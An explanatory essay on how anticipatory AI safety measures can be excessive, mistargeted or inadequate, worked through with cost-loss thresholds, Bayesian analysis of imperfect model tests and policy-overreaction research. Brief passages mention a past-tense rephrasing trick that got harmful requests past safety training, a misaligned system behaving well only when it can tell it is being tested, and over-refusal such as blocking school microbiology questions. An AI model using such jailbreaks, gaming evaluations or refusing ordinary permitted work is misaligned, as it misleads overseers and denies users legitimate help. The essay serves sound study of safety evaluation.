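# How safety measures for AI taken in advance can be excessive, mistargeted or inadequate

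## What a safety measure taken in advance is, and three ways it can fail

A safety measure taken in advance is a step to reduce a harm before anyone has observed it, such as installing sprinklers in a new hotel. In artificial intelligence (AI), examples include tests that developers run on a model before release, filters that block requests for weapons advice, and laws that bind the makers of systems nobody has built yet. People planning these measures have little evidence to go on, so they may do too much, guard against the wrong thing, or do too little.

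Writers on AI policy usually present this as a dilemma. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the science to which 96 experts contributed, calls it the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, sometimes improve fast and without warning, so policymakers must often decide before much evidence exists. Early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that early action can entrench interventions that do not work, and that some interventions may do harm. It also describes a case of early action from 2025, when several developers released new models with extra safeguards because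 their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Researchers still dispute how much evidence policy should require for such a step.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concede that research on future problems may study mitigations that later prove "infeasible, disproportionate, or unnecessary". For most risks, they prefer to release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong, and tighten the rules where problems occur. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. The comparison is imperfect because the American reform of 1978 removed controls on fares and routes but kept the safety rules.

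Shah and colleagues do not conclude that developers should always wait, because some harms would damage humanity so significantly that developers can't wait to observe them. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to calculate beforehand that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues therefore work now on risks whose underlying capabilities they can foresee, and defer more speculative ones until there is more evidence. Because a deferred risk has to become visible before it causes harm, deferral relies on their stated assumption that AI capabilities will not jump far in a single step while computing power and research effort grow gradually.

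The phrases "turn out" and "later prove" conflate the complaint that the measure was a bad bet with the complaint that it was a good bet but happened not to be needed. Separating the two requires some definitions.

### The terms

A hazard is a condition or event that could cause harm, whether or not the planner knows of it. An anticipatory measure is a step taken to reduce a harm before it appears. The measure can apply from the start, or it can be an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a named safety step when a named warning sign or capability appears. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues say such frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments.

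An excessive measure costs more than the reduction in expected harm it buys, on the information available when the planner chose it. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.) A mistargeted measure puts its effort into the wrong hazard, the wrong indicator or the wrong place, whatever its size. An inadequate measure is aimed at the right hazard but is too weak, too late or too narrow, when a stronger one would have been worth its cost. In symbols, let $c(m)$ be the cost of measure $m$ and $h(m)$ the expected harm that remains with it in place, with $h(0)$ for no measure at all. Then $m$ is excessive if

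$$c(m) > h(0) - h(m)$$

and inadequate if some stronger measure $m'$ against the same hazard satisfies

$$h(m) - h(m') > c(m') - c(m).$$

Mistargeting is a failure of direction rather than amount, so increasing or reducing the effort does not correct it. A mistargeted measure will usually fail the cost test as well, because it achieves almost nothing, but merely cutting it back saves money without reducing the real hazard. Even the two failures of amount, excess and inadequacy, are not strict opposites, because the same measure can be both. A flood wall built a metre too low to hold back the water is excessive because it cost money and keeps nobody dry. If another metre would have repaid its price, the wall is also inadequate.

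A single plan can be excessive in one part, mistargeted in another and inadequate in a third, so asking whether it does too much or too little about safety would not help. For example, a developer might refuse every question about microbiology, including school homework, for a small gain in safety. It might assign nearly all its testers to attack the model in English, although safeguards can fail when users write in a language that was rare in the training data. And it might protect the model's files with a single password when much stronger protection would be cheap.

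### What the planner knows about the hazard

A risk is known when everyone accepts that the hazard exists and has a fair idea of how often it occurs, as fire insurers do with fires. Few AI risks are known this well. Bengio lists scams and non-consensual intimate imagery among the well-established harms, but reliable statistics on how often they occur are still lacking.

In loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts can describe this outcome but disagree about how probable it is. Some consider it implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. Planners can still calculate with these probabilities, but their answers will depend on whose estimate they use.

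Deep uncertainty goes further, in that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes, and no evidence they could obtain would resolve the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues describe the overall course of general-purpose AI as deeply uncertain. They say that by 2030 progress could have levelled off near present abilities, slowed, held steady or accelerated dramatically, and that the social effects of any given level of ability depend on how people deploy the systems and respond to them.

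A planner who leaves a hazard off the list gives it no probability at all, not even a low one that could be raised when signs of the hazard appear. Researchers found, for instance, that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. A tester whose list of attacks lacked that trick had made no judgment about how likely it was. Bengio and colleagues regard some omissions as unavoidable, because the uses of these systems are too varied for anyone to design tests for every way they might fail. Deferred risks differ from omitted ones because planners have identified them. Shah and colleagues, for example, put off work on goal drift, a change in a system's aims as it reasons during use, but recommended watching for the abilities that would make it plausible.

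### A formal version from AI planning

In AI planning, a branch of computer science, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) uses AI planning to define precisely what it means for an agent to prepare for trouble. In its example, an agent in a grid world must walk to beacons and switch them on. After any move, wind may push the agent five squares west. If the agent lands in a sandpit, it needs three actions to dig itself out.

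The agent first looks for weak points in its plan, which are conditions that many steps require and few steps establish. In the example, all eight moves in the plan require that the agent can move, and only the starting state establishes this. Next the agent looks for what Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer call conditioning events, which are actions whose effects would cancel a condition that some step in the plan requires. There are four in the example, because the wind could blow the agent into a pit after any of its first four moves. Finally the agent adds anticipatory actions, which reduce the impact of those events. Here it buys and packs a grappling hook, which takes two actions and lets it leave a sandpit in one action instead of three. The number of actions the agent expects this preparation to save is its "anticipatory expectation".

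Whether the hook is worth having depends on how often the agent lands in the sand:

| Landings in a sandpit | Actions spent without the hook | Actions spent with the hook | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent never lands in a pit, it has wasted two actions. If it lands in a pit once, it has neither gained nor lost actions overall, and the hook gives a net saving only from the second landing.

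Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer also propose a score for the preparation. They multiply the share of identified events that the agent has mitigated by one minus the ratio of cost to impact:

$$\frac{4}{4} \times \left(1 - \frac{2}{3+3+3+3}\right) = 0.83$$

This calculation overstates the hook's value. It counts three actions saved per landing, although the agent still spends one action getting out. With two saved per landing, the score falls to 0.75. More important, the calculation ignores probabilities. The twelve in the denominator is the number of actions the agent would lose if the wind struck all four times. Suppose each of the four events has probability $p$. The hook then saves an expected $8p$ actions and uses two, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is above one quarter. At $p = 0.1$, the agent uses two actions to save an expected 0.8, which makes the hook an excessive measure, but its original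 score is still 0.83.

The same small world can also illustrate the other failures. Suppose the shop also sells a spade, for one action, that cuts digging from three actions to two. At $p = 0.5$ the agent can expect two landings, so the spade saves two actions for the one spent buying it. The spade is worth buying but inadequate, because the hook would save two more actions for one more action spent. If a flat battery is the likelier trouble on this journey, the hook is mistargeted, however few actions it takes to buy. The score would not reveal this because it includes only identified events, so an agent that has never thought of batteries can still get a full coverage score.

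Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer offered all this as a definition with one worked example and left experiments to future work, so it would be unfair to treat the score as a tested tool. But they are firm that an assessment should be based on the potential benefit of mitigation, not on whether any particular future comes to pass.

### Why the verdict cannot wait for the outcome

Judging a measure ex ante means judging it by what could be known when it was chosen, while judging it ex post means judging it by how things turned out. Four cases show how far the two judgments can differ.

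Suppose a family pays 500 a year for thirty years to insure a house worth 300,000. The chance of losing the house to fire is one in a thousand each year, and it never burns. The family has spent 15,000 and received nothing. Economists define regret as the difference between what an option costs in a given state of the world and what the best option for that state would have cost. The family therefore has a regret of 500 in each year without a fire, while an uninsured family would have a regret of 299,500 in a year with one. Nobody calls the insurance a mistake just because the house never burned. But the expected loss is only 300 a year, less than the premium, so every such policy is excessive if harm is measured only in money. Insurance makes sense because losing a home is far worse for a family than paying the same sum in small instalments, and a planner has to measure harm in a way that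 reflects this.

A precaution can also work so well that the danger never appears. In 2025, for example, developers added safeguards to keep chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. If no novice ever builds such a weapon with a chatbot's help, the safeguards may have prevented it, or the laboratory work may always have been too hard for novices. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of such material barriers remains difficult to assess. Only an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguards can show whether they made a difference, and the planner needed that estimate at the start.

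Suppose a town between the sea and a river spends its whole budget on a sea wall, and then the river floods it. If old records showed that the river was the greater danger, the wall was mistargeted from the day the council voted for it, and would have been even if the river had not flooded for a century afterward. But if the river had never flooded before and no survey could have found the risk, the council did nothing wrong ex ante. The standard is what the council could have known, which is stricter than what it did know, so failing to check the records would not excuse it.

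A neighbouring town does build its defence on the river side, but only as a row of knee-high sandbags. Its records show waist-high floods every decade or so, and a proper bank would cost less than the damage it would prevent, so the sandbags are inadequate. If the next ten years are dry, they will look thrifty in hindsight, but only because the town was lucky. If a proper bank cost more than the houses behind it were worth, the sandbags would be the right choice, even if a flood later came over them.

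Outcomes still help test the estimates, though a single outcome is much weaker evidence than a long run of them. If the family had put the yearly chance of fire at one in ten, thirty years without a fire would have had a probability of about 4 per cent, and the family should start to doubt its figure.

### Disproportion on purpose

The discussion so far has treated disproportionate measures as mistakes. Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also did so at first. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) dealt with policies that are "too much" or "too soon" and based its explanation on overconfidence, the tendency to place too much faith in one's own intuitions. But *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (Maor, 2018) argued that governments sometimes choose disproportionate measures deliberately, carry them out as planned, and succeed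 with them.

Maor defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without producing offsetting benefits, and an underreaction as one whose net benefit is smaller than that of an alternative policy. An overreaction is close to an excessive measure, but underreaction is much broader than inadequacy. It also covers policies aimed at the wrong problem, since they do worse than some alternative. Read literally, it even covers every overreaction, since doing nothing would have been better. Maor has no separate term for mistargeting.

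Maor's leading example of deliberate overreaction is the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Central banks followed a Victorian rule that in a panic they should lend freely, at a high rate and on good collateral. Maor argues that overreaction is built into this rule, because in a panic nobody can say what collateral is worth. Within a month of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the United States Congress had allocated $700 billion to the banking crisis. It cut the sum to $475 billion after banks and the economy had steadied. Words can have a similar effect. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and Maor thinks the promise worked partly because it was vague, unconditional and easy to understand.

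These successes were probably not excessive in the sense defined above. If an unlimited promise stops a panic, that is a benefit, and the policy may well have been worth its cost once that benefit is counted. Maor shows that a response can look out of proportion to the visible problem and still be a sound choice, because its size persuades people.

Maor's *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019) ties intentional overreaction largely to politicians who are vulnerable to voters and want to pander to opinion or signal an extreme position. On his university page, Maor writes that such a response can be highly effective because it damages political rivals or shapes voters' perceptions favourably. Such a measure can succeed for the minister and be plainly excessive for the public, so we have to decide whose costs and benefits count before we can call a policy proportionate. *Strategic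 Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) makes that judgment harder because it counts perceived costs and benefits alongside objective ones.

In a deliberate underreaction, policymakers put cost first. Maor's example is Britain's "no-regret" approach to climate adaptation, under which the government prefers measures that bring net benefits in every projected future and does not tailor any of them to the extremes. He judges the approach in hindsight, writing that the defences failed when the predicted winter floods came. To show that it was already inadequate when ministers chose it, one would need to know what stronger defences would have cost and how likely the floods seemed at the time.

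It is hard to prove that policymakers intended a disproportionate response. Maor asks for evidence that they saw the option as disproportionate, set its policy instruments in a way very likely to produce that result, and thought through and debated the decision. In practice, this requires first-hand accounts. The difficulty matters for AI because Maor lists waiting for more information as part of the rhetoric of underreaction, and a policymaker who sincerely accepts the side of the evidence dilemma that favours waiting would make the same argument.

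## A worked example with two hazards and an imperfect test

The cost test is simplest to apply when there is one hazard and one possible precaution.

### When a single precaution is worth its price

Suppose a hazard has probability $p$ and would cause a loss $L$. A measure costs $C$ and removes a share $e$ of that loss. Without the measure, the planner expects to lose $pL$. With it, the planner pays $C$ for certain and still expects to lose $p(1-e)L$. The measure is worth taking if

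$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

A filter that costs 8 and prevents 80 per cent of a loss of 100 is worth buying if the probability of the hazard is above 10 per cent.

If the measure removes the whole loss, the threshold is $C/L$. Researchers on weather forecasting have used this "cost-loss" model since the 1960s. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses the example of a hazard such as frost that occurs on one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. Over thirty days, someone who never protects can expect to lose one day's damage, while always protecting costs three times as much. Never protecting is better because the probability of the hazard, one in thirty, is below the threshold of one in ten.

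The same rule appears in other fields. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to checking an answer for faults before releasing it. With a 30 per cent chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20 per cent of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40 per cent. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) allows for partial protection and gives the threshold as $C/(L+C-M)$, where $M$ is the client's total cost if the event happens despite the precaution. This is equivalent to $C/(eL)$, because $M$ includes the cost of the precaution, so $M = C + (1-e)L$ and the denominator reduces to $eL$.

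A planner can make two kinds of error. A false alarm means taking the measure when the hazard does not come, which wastes $C$. A miss means not taking it when the hazard comes, which costs $eL - C$ more than acting would have. For the filter, a false alarm costs 8 and a miss costs 72. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, which gives 8/80, or 10 per cent as before.

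*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for donated kidneys in this way. Officials can offer a kidney to patients in waitlist order and risk having to discard it, or place it out of order and bypass people with higher priority. The paper treats an unnecessary bypass as half as bad as a potential discard, so officials should place a kidney out of order when the chance that nobody accepts it within 100 offers is above one third.

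The filter is worth its price at a probability of 11 per cent, even though it will prove unnecessary about eight times in nine. Roulston and Smith recast the fable in these terms in *The boy who cried wolf*. Responding to the boy mostly took the villagers away from their work, while ignoring a real wolf could lose them part of the flock. By the threshold rule, if the sheep were valuable enough, the villagers should have kept responding to a boy who was usually wrong.

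### An invented release decision

Suppose that a developer is about to release an AI model and faces two hazards. The example and its figures are invented. Hazard A might be a wave of fraud and hazard B a serious cyberattack, but the reasoning doesn't depend on what they are. A has probability 0.2 and would cause 100 units of harm. B has probability 0.1 and would cause 300. The two never occur together, so the probability of neither is 0.7.

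The developer can guard against A, B or both. Each guard removes 80 per cent of the loss from its hazard and costs 8, so both cost 16. The developer can instead delay the release, which costs 40 and removes 95 per cent of either loss.

| Option | Price | Expected harm left from A | Expected harm left from B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Guard A | 8 | 4 | 30 | 42 |
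| Guard B | 8 | 20 | 6 | 34 |
| Guard both | 16 | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Delay | 40 | 1 | 1.5 | 42.5 |

The developer should buy both guards. Because neither guard affects the other hazard, the developer can apply the threshold rule to each separately. Guard A is worth buying if the probability of hazard A is above 0.1, and guard B if the probability of hazard B is above 8/240, or about 0.033. Both probabilities are above their thresholds. Hazard B is half as likely as hazard A but would do three times as much harm, so guard B prevents more expected harm (24) than guard A (16) for the same price.

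Delay is a less obvious case. The two guards prevent 40 at a cost of 16, while delay prevents 47.5 at a cost of 40. Moving from the guards to delay costs another 24 and prevents only another 7.5, so the excess is all in that step. A developer who compared delay only with doing nothing would miss this, because delay prevents more than it costs and so isn't excessive by the previous section's definition. The cost test therefore has to apply to each addition to a plan as well as to the plan as a whole.

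### Three planners with mistaken beliefs

The prices and losses stay fixed, and we assume that the evidence available at the time supports probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. Three planners compare the same five options using different probabilities. A pessimist uses 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and so believes that something is bound to go wrong. A second planner correctly uses 0.2 for A but omits B. An optimist uses 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B. The table shows the expected cost of each option as each planner would calculate it.

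| Option | Evidence (A 0.2, B 0.1) | Pessimist (A 0.6, B 0.4) | B omitted (A 0.2) | Optimist (A 0.02, B 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| Guard A | 42 | 140 | 12 | 11.4 |
| Guard B | 34 | 92 | 28 | 10.6 |
| Guard both | 26 | 52 | 20 | 17 |
| Delay | 42.5 | 49 | 41 | 40.25 |
| Planner's choice | Guard both | Delay | Guard A | Do nothing |
| Expected cost of that choice on the evidence | 26 | 42.5 | 42 | 50 |
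| Loss against the best choice | 0 | 16.5 | 16 | 24 |

The pessimist's choice of delay is excessive. Delay removes an extra 15 per cent of the harm expected with no protection, and that reduction must be worth more than 24 for delay to be better than the guards. This is true only if the expected harm is above 160. The pessimist estimates it at 180, but the evidence supports an estimate of 50.

The planner who omitted B has a mistargeted plan because all the effort went to the hazard with the smaller expected harm. The guard against A is still worth its price, since it costs 8 and prevents 16. A better guard against A wouldn't help much. Even one that removed A's loss entirely, at the same price, would leave the developer with an expected cost of 38, which is higher than with an ordinary guard on B.

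The optimist's choice is an extreme case of inadequacy, because the planner does nothing. The two guards would have prevented losses of 40 at a cost of 16. The optimist loses more than the pessimist in this example, but only because of the numbers chosen. If delay had cost 50, the pessimist would have used both guards and lost nothing.

A mistaken belief about the probabilities does damage only when it changes the planner's choice, and that takes quite a large error. Suppose the planner gets both probabilities wrong by the same factor. If the estimates are between half and 3.2 times the right values, the planner still guards against both hazards and loses nothing. Between a third and a half, the planner drops guard A and loses 8. Below a third, the planner does nothing and loses 24. Above 3.2 times, the planner delays and loses 16.5.

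### What a clean test result is worth

Before choosing, the developer could test the model. Suppose the test is free and never raises a false alarm. If a hazard is present, the test detects it half the time and identifies which hazard it is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests of AI systems in a similar way. It treats the highest level of danger that testers find as a lower bound on what the system can do, so the tests can understate the danger but not exaggerate it.

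Imagine 1,000 releases like this one. In 200 of them hazard A is present, in 100 hazard B is, and in 700 neither. The test catches A in 100 releases and B in 50. The other 850 come back clean, and among them are 100 with hazard A and 50 with hazard B. After a clean result, then, the probability of A is 100/850, or about 0.12, and the probability of B is 50/850, or about 0.06. This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols, for a hazard with prior probability $p_i$, a test that catches a share $s$ of hazards, and a total hazard probability $P$, is

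$$\Pr(i \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p_i(1-s)}{1-sP}.$$

About one in six releases that test clean still has a hazard. Doctors face the same problem. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter for physicians, considers patients with typical angina, a chest pain brought on by exertion, 90 per cent of whom have coronary artery disease. The exercise test detects about 70 per cent of cases and gives a false positive in about 15 per cent of patients without the disease. After a normal result, the probability of disease is still 76 per cent, far above the level at which most physicians would begin treatment. The chapter concludes that a doctor should order a test only if the result could change what happens to the patient.

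Applying that principle to the developer gives a slightly surprising answer:

| Test result | Probability | Best action | Expected cost | Cost of guarding both anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds A | 0.10 | Guard A | 28 | 36 |
| Finds B | 0.05 | Delay | 55 | 76 |
| Clean | 0.85 | Guard both | 21.88 | 21.88 |

If the developer takes the best action after each test result, the expected cost is 24.15, compared with 26 without the test, so the developer should pay no more than 1.85 for the test. This saving comes entirely from the alarms. If the test finds A, the developer saves the price of guard B. If it finds B, a delay becomes worth its extra cost, because it removes 95 per cent of a loss of 300 that is now certain. A clean result does not change the best action, since the probabilities of 0.12 and 0.06 are both still above the thresholds for the guards.

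With perfect information, the developer would guard against A whenever A was present, delay whenever B was present, and otherwise spend nothing, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 55 = 11.1. Perfect information is therefore worth 14.9, and a test that catches half of the hazards provides only about an eighth of that value.

The planner who left B off the list gets even less from testing. Suppose this planner's test looks only for A and catches it half the time. On the planner's figures, a clean result lowers the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.11. That is still above the 0.1 threshold, so the planner guards against A whatever the test finds, and the test is worth nothing. No number of clean results would lead the planner to consider B either, because leaving B off the list gives it a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise.

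Sometimes the developer should skip the test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who can do nothing, test, or treat without testing. Suppose A is the developer's only hazard and the test costs 1. Below a probability of about 2.8 per cent, the developer should neither test nor buy the guard. Between 2.8 and about 15.9 per cent, it should test and buy the guard only if the test finds something. Above 15.9 per cent, it should buy the guard without testing, because the hazard is likely enough that a clean result wouldn't save enough money to pay for the test.

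### Reading a clean result as proof of safety

Now suppose the developer treats a clean result as proof that the model is safe, and releases it without guards. After an alarm it still does the right thing. In 1,000 releases it will release 100 with hazard A and 50 with hazard B, all unprotected. The expected cost is

$$0.1 \times 28 + 0.05 \times 55 + 0.1 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 300 = 30.55.$$

This is 6.40 more than with correct use of the test and 4.55 more than with no test at all, so the developer would have been better off not running it. The harm came from dropping two guards that were still worth having, since the test itself gave no false information.

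*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives the general result behind this. It defines overreaction as moving further from one's prior belief than Bayes' rule allows, and shows that anyone who overreacts would be better off without information in at least one decision. In its example, a gamble pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 60 per cent. That probability starts at 50 per cent, and a favourable signal should raise it to 56.25 per cent, which is not enough. Someone who overreacts and believes it is 62.5 per cent takes the gamble and loses 1.875 on average.

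Underreaction, which means stopping somewhere between the prior and the correct belief, is a milder fault. It can waste information but can never make a person worse off than having none. In the release example it wouldn't waste any, because a developer who acted on alarms and ignored every clean result would guard against both hazards after a clean result, which is the correct choice.

How bad it is to trust a clean result depends on how many hazards the test catches:

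| Share of hazards caught | Expected cost, test used correctly | Expected cost, clean result taken as proof |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.08 | 40.28 |
| 50% | 24.15 | 30.55 |
| 75% | 20.83 | 20.83 |
| 90% | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| 100% | 11.10 | 11.10 |

Once the test catches more than about 62 per cent, even a developer who misreads clean results as proof of safety does better than one with no test. Above about 74 per cent, the misreading is still a mistake but does no harm, because a clean result then brings both hazards below their thresholds and releasing without guards is the right choice.

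If the developer runs the test twice and the runs are independent, together they catch 75 per cent of hazards, and two clean results justify releasing without guards. Likewise, in Bova and colleagues' model, the chance of a miss falls exponentially as testers add sensitivity. But if the second run misses the same hazards as the first, it adds nothing, and a developer who relies on it is back at 30.55. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns doctors about assuming independence, which it says people seldom check.

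With many tests, the result depends even more on the assumption. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes what it calls a naïve safety case. The case starts with even odds that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and assumes that a misaligned system would misbehave on 1 per cent of inputs, independently each time. Just under a thousand clean tests then reduce the odds of misalignment to 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and a system that could tell the two apart might behave well only in tests.

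More trials may not help when harmful behaviour is rare. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that below a certain rate of harm, no harm-free run within the testers' budget is informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Testers then need to detect more, for instance with a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, likewise says that passing a red-team evaluation does not fully guarantee safety, and recommends wider safety margins until better methods exist.

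### Which results would survive different numbers

The ranking of the five options, the sizes of the three planners' losses, and the finding that the misread test is worse than no test all depend on the invented figures. For example, delay would be the best choice if it cost less than 23.5, or if the guards removed less than 47 per cent of the losses they are meant to stop.

Four results don't depend on the numbers in the example. The threshold rule follows from the algebra for any planner who wants to minimize expected cost. Acting on a false belief never has a lower expected cost, judged by the evidence, than the best choice. If a test can miss a hazard but never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of that hazard but cannot reduce it to zero. Free information, used correctly, never raises the expected cost for a planner who follows Bayes' rule.

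That last result holds only under two conditions. First, no other players can be responding to the planner, because *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points to cases where a player would prefer to know less when others respond. Second, the planner must have precise probabilities, because *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the guarantee fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise.

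Minimising expected loss is one possible aim, and keeping very large total losses unlikely is another. Stephenson compares the two for the same frost-like hazard and an imperfect warning system. Expected loss is lowest when the user accepts false alarms on 8 per cent of the days without an event. To keep extreme losses as low as possible, the user should accept false alarms on 23 per cent of those days. Someone who could not survive a very bad month might therefore reasonably buy protection that is not justified under the simple threshold rule.

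Real planners also have to estimate the probabilities and losses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as a common unit for comparing AI companies' thresholds for misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify may do more damage than one available only through the company's own interface. They describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative priors, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

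Even the baseline damage from cyberattacks is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central figure. If the losses in the release example were equally uncertain, a developer who used the top of the range would still buy both guards, while one who used the bottom, a fifth of the central figure, would do nothing.

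When people can't agree on a figure, it may be enough to report the value at which the conclusion changes. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) recommends this for policies whose costs are hard to measure. Analysts vary the ratio of the policy's cost to the cost of the bad outcome and report, for instance, that the policy is worthwhile up to a ratio of 0.43. Readers can then judge whether the ratio is above or below that value.

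Pollack and colleagues use a similar idea to decide when their system may recommend an action. Each of their two simple models gives a range for the chance that a patient will accept a kidney early, and recommends an action only if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. The system then acts unless the models conflict or neither makes a recommendation. In their test data, it made a decision on 93.5 per cent of the kidneys and set aside the rest for individual review. In the release example, a developer who knew only that A's probability was between 0.12 and 0.3, and B's between 0.05 and 0.2, would know enough to adopt both guards. If A's range began at 0.05 instead, guard B would still be worth adopting, but guard A would be in doubt.

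## Excessive measures

In the release example, delay was clearly excessive because the cost of every option was given. In practice, somebody has to work out those costs, and Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, complains that people who propose rules for AI sometimes overlook them. Zhang calls this the "free lunch" fallacy, a phrase borrowed from the economist Harold Demsetz.

### What a precaution costs

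The most visible cost is direct spending on staff, equipment and computing power. Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

A precaution also deprives people of whatever they would have gained without it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies' policies are slowing public access to AI agents that can operate biological software. Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI lists so many kinds of illegal output that it amounts to a zero-risk standard. Zhang argues that such a standard frightens providers into turning ChatGPT into a "Sorry"GPT. Zhang's essay doesn't count refused answers,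 so the size of this loss is unknown.

Effort spent on one hazard is also unavailable for others, though clear examples of this in AI are hard to find. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its new classifiers covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to some chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The biology work may have delayed protections against those other threats, but showing this would require knowing what the engineers would have built instead.

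Finally, some rules are hard to repeal. Suppose a rule costs 1 a year and prevents expected harm of 4, all of it in the first two years. The rule is worth having if legislators repeal it after two years, when it has cost 2, but excessive if it stays in force for ten and costs 10. China issued its 2023 rules as "interim measures", and Zhang was still criticising them in October 2025. That is weak evidence that rules are hard to repeal, since a rule may last because officials still want it. Companies can reverse their own precautions more easily. Anthropic reserved the right in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) to switch off the safeguards on Opus 4 if it found that the model didn't need them.

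### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate what share of national income society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone.

A typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as spending rises. Survivors go on to a future worth $V$, which the person discounts by a factor $\beta$ because it comes later. If $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption, the person chooses $x$ to maximise

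$$u(y-x) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V.$$

At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs exactly as much satisfaction as it is expected to save:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V.$$

This is the test that delay failed in the release example, applied one dollar at a time. Now multiply both sides by $x$ and divide by $u'(c)\,c$. The left side becomes $x/c$. If $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, then $x = sy$ and $c = (1-s)y$, so $x/c$ is $s/(1-s)$. Multiplying and dividing the right side by $\delta(x)$ gives

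$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}}_{\text{elasticity}} \times \underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}.$$

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. For the risk he takes 1 per cent over the next two decades. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives

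$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%,$$

or roughly $1,500 per American per year.

When Jones solves the full model, the best share is 15.8 per cent of GDP, or about $13,400 per person per year. The difference from the rough calculation comes from the elasticity. The full model assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the elasticity at the best level of spending is 0.275, more than 27 times the figure in the rough calculation. The other two factors shrink. Spending lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent, and the value of life falls to about 103 years of consumption because survivors have ten fewer years left, people discount the future, and those who pay for safety have less to live on. The product of the three factors is about 0.19, which corresponds to a share of about 16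 per cent.

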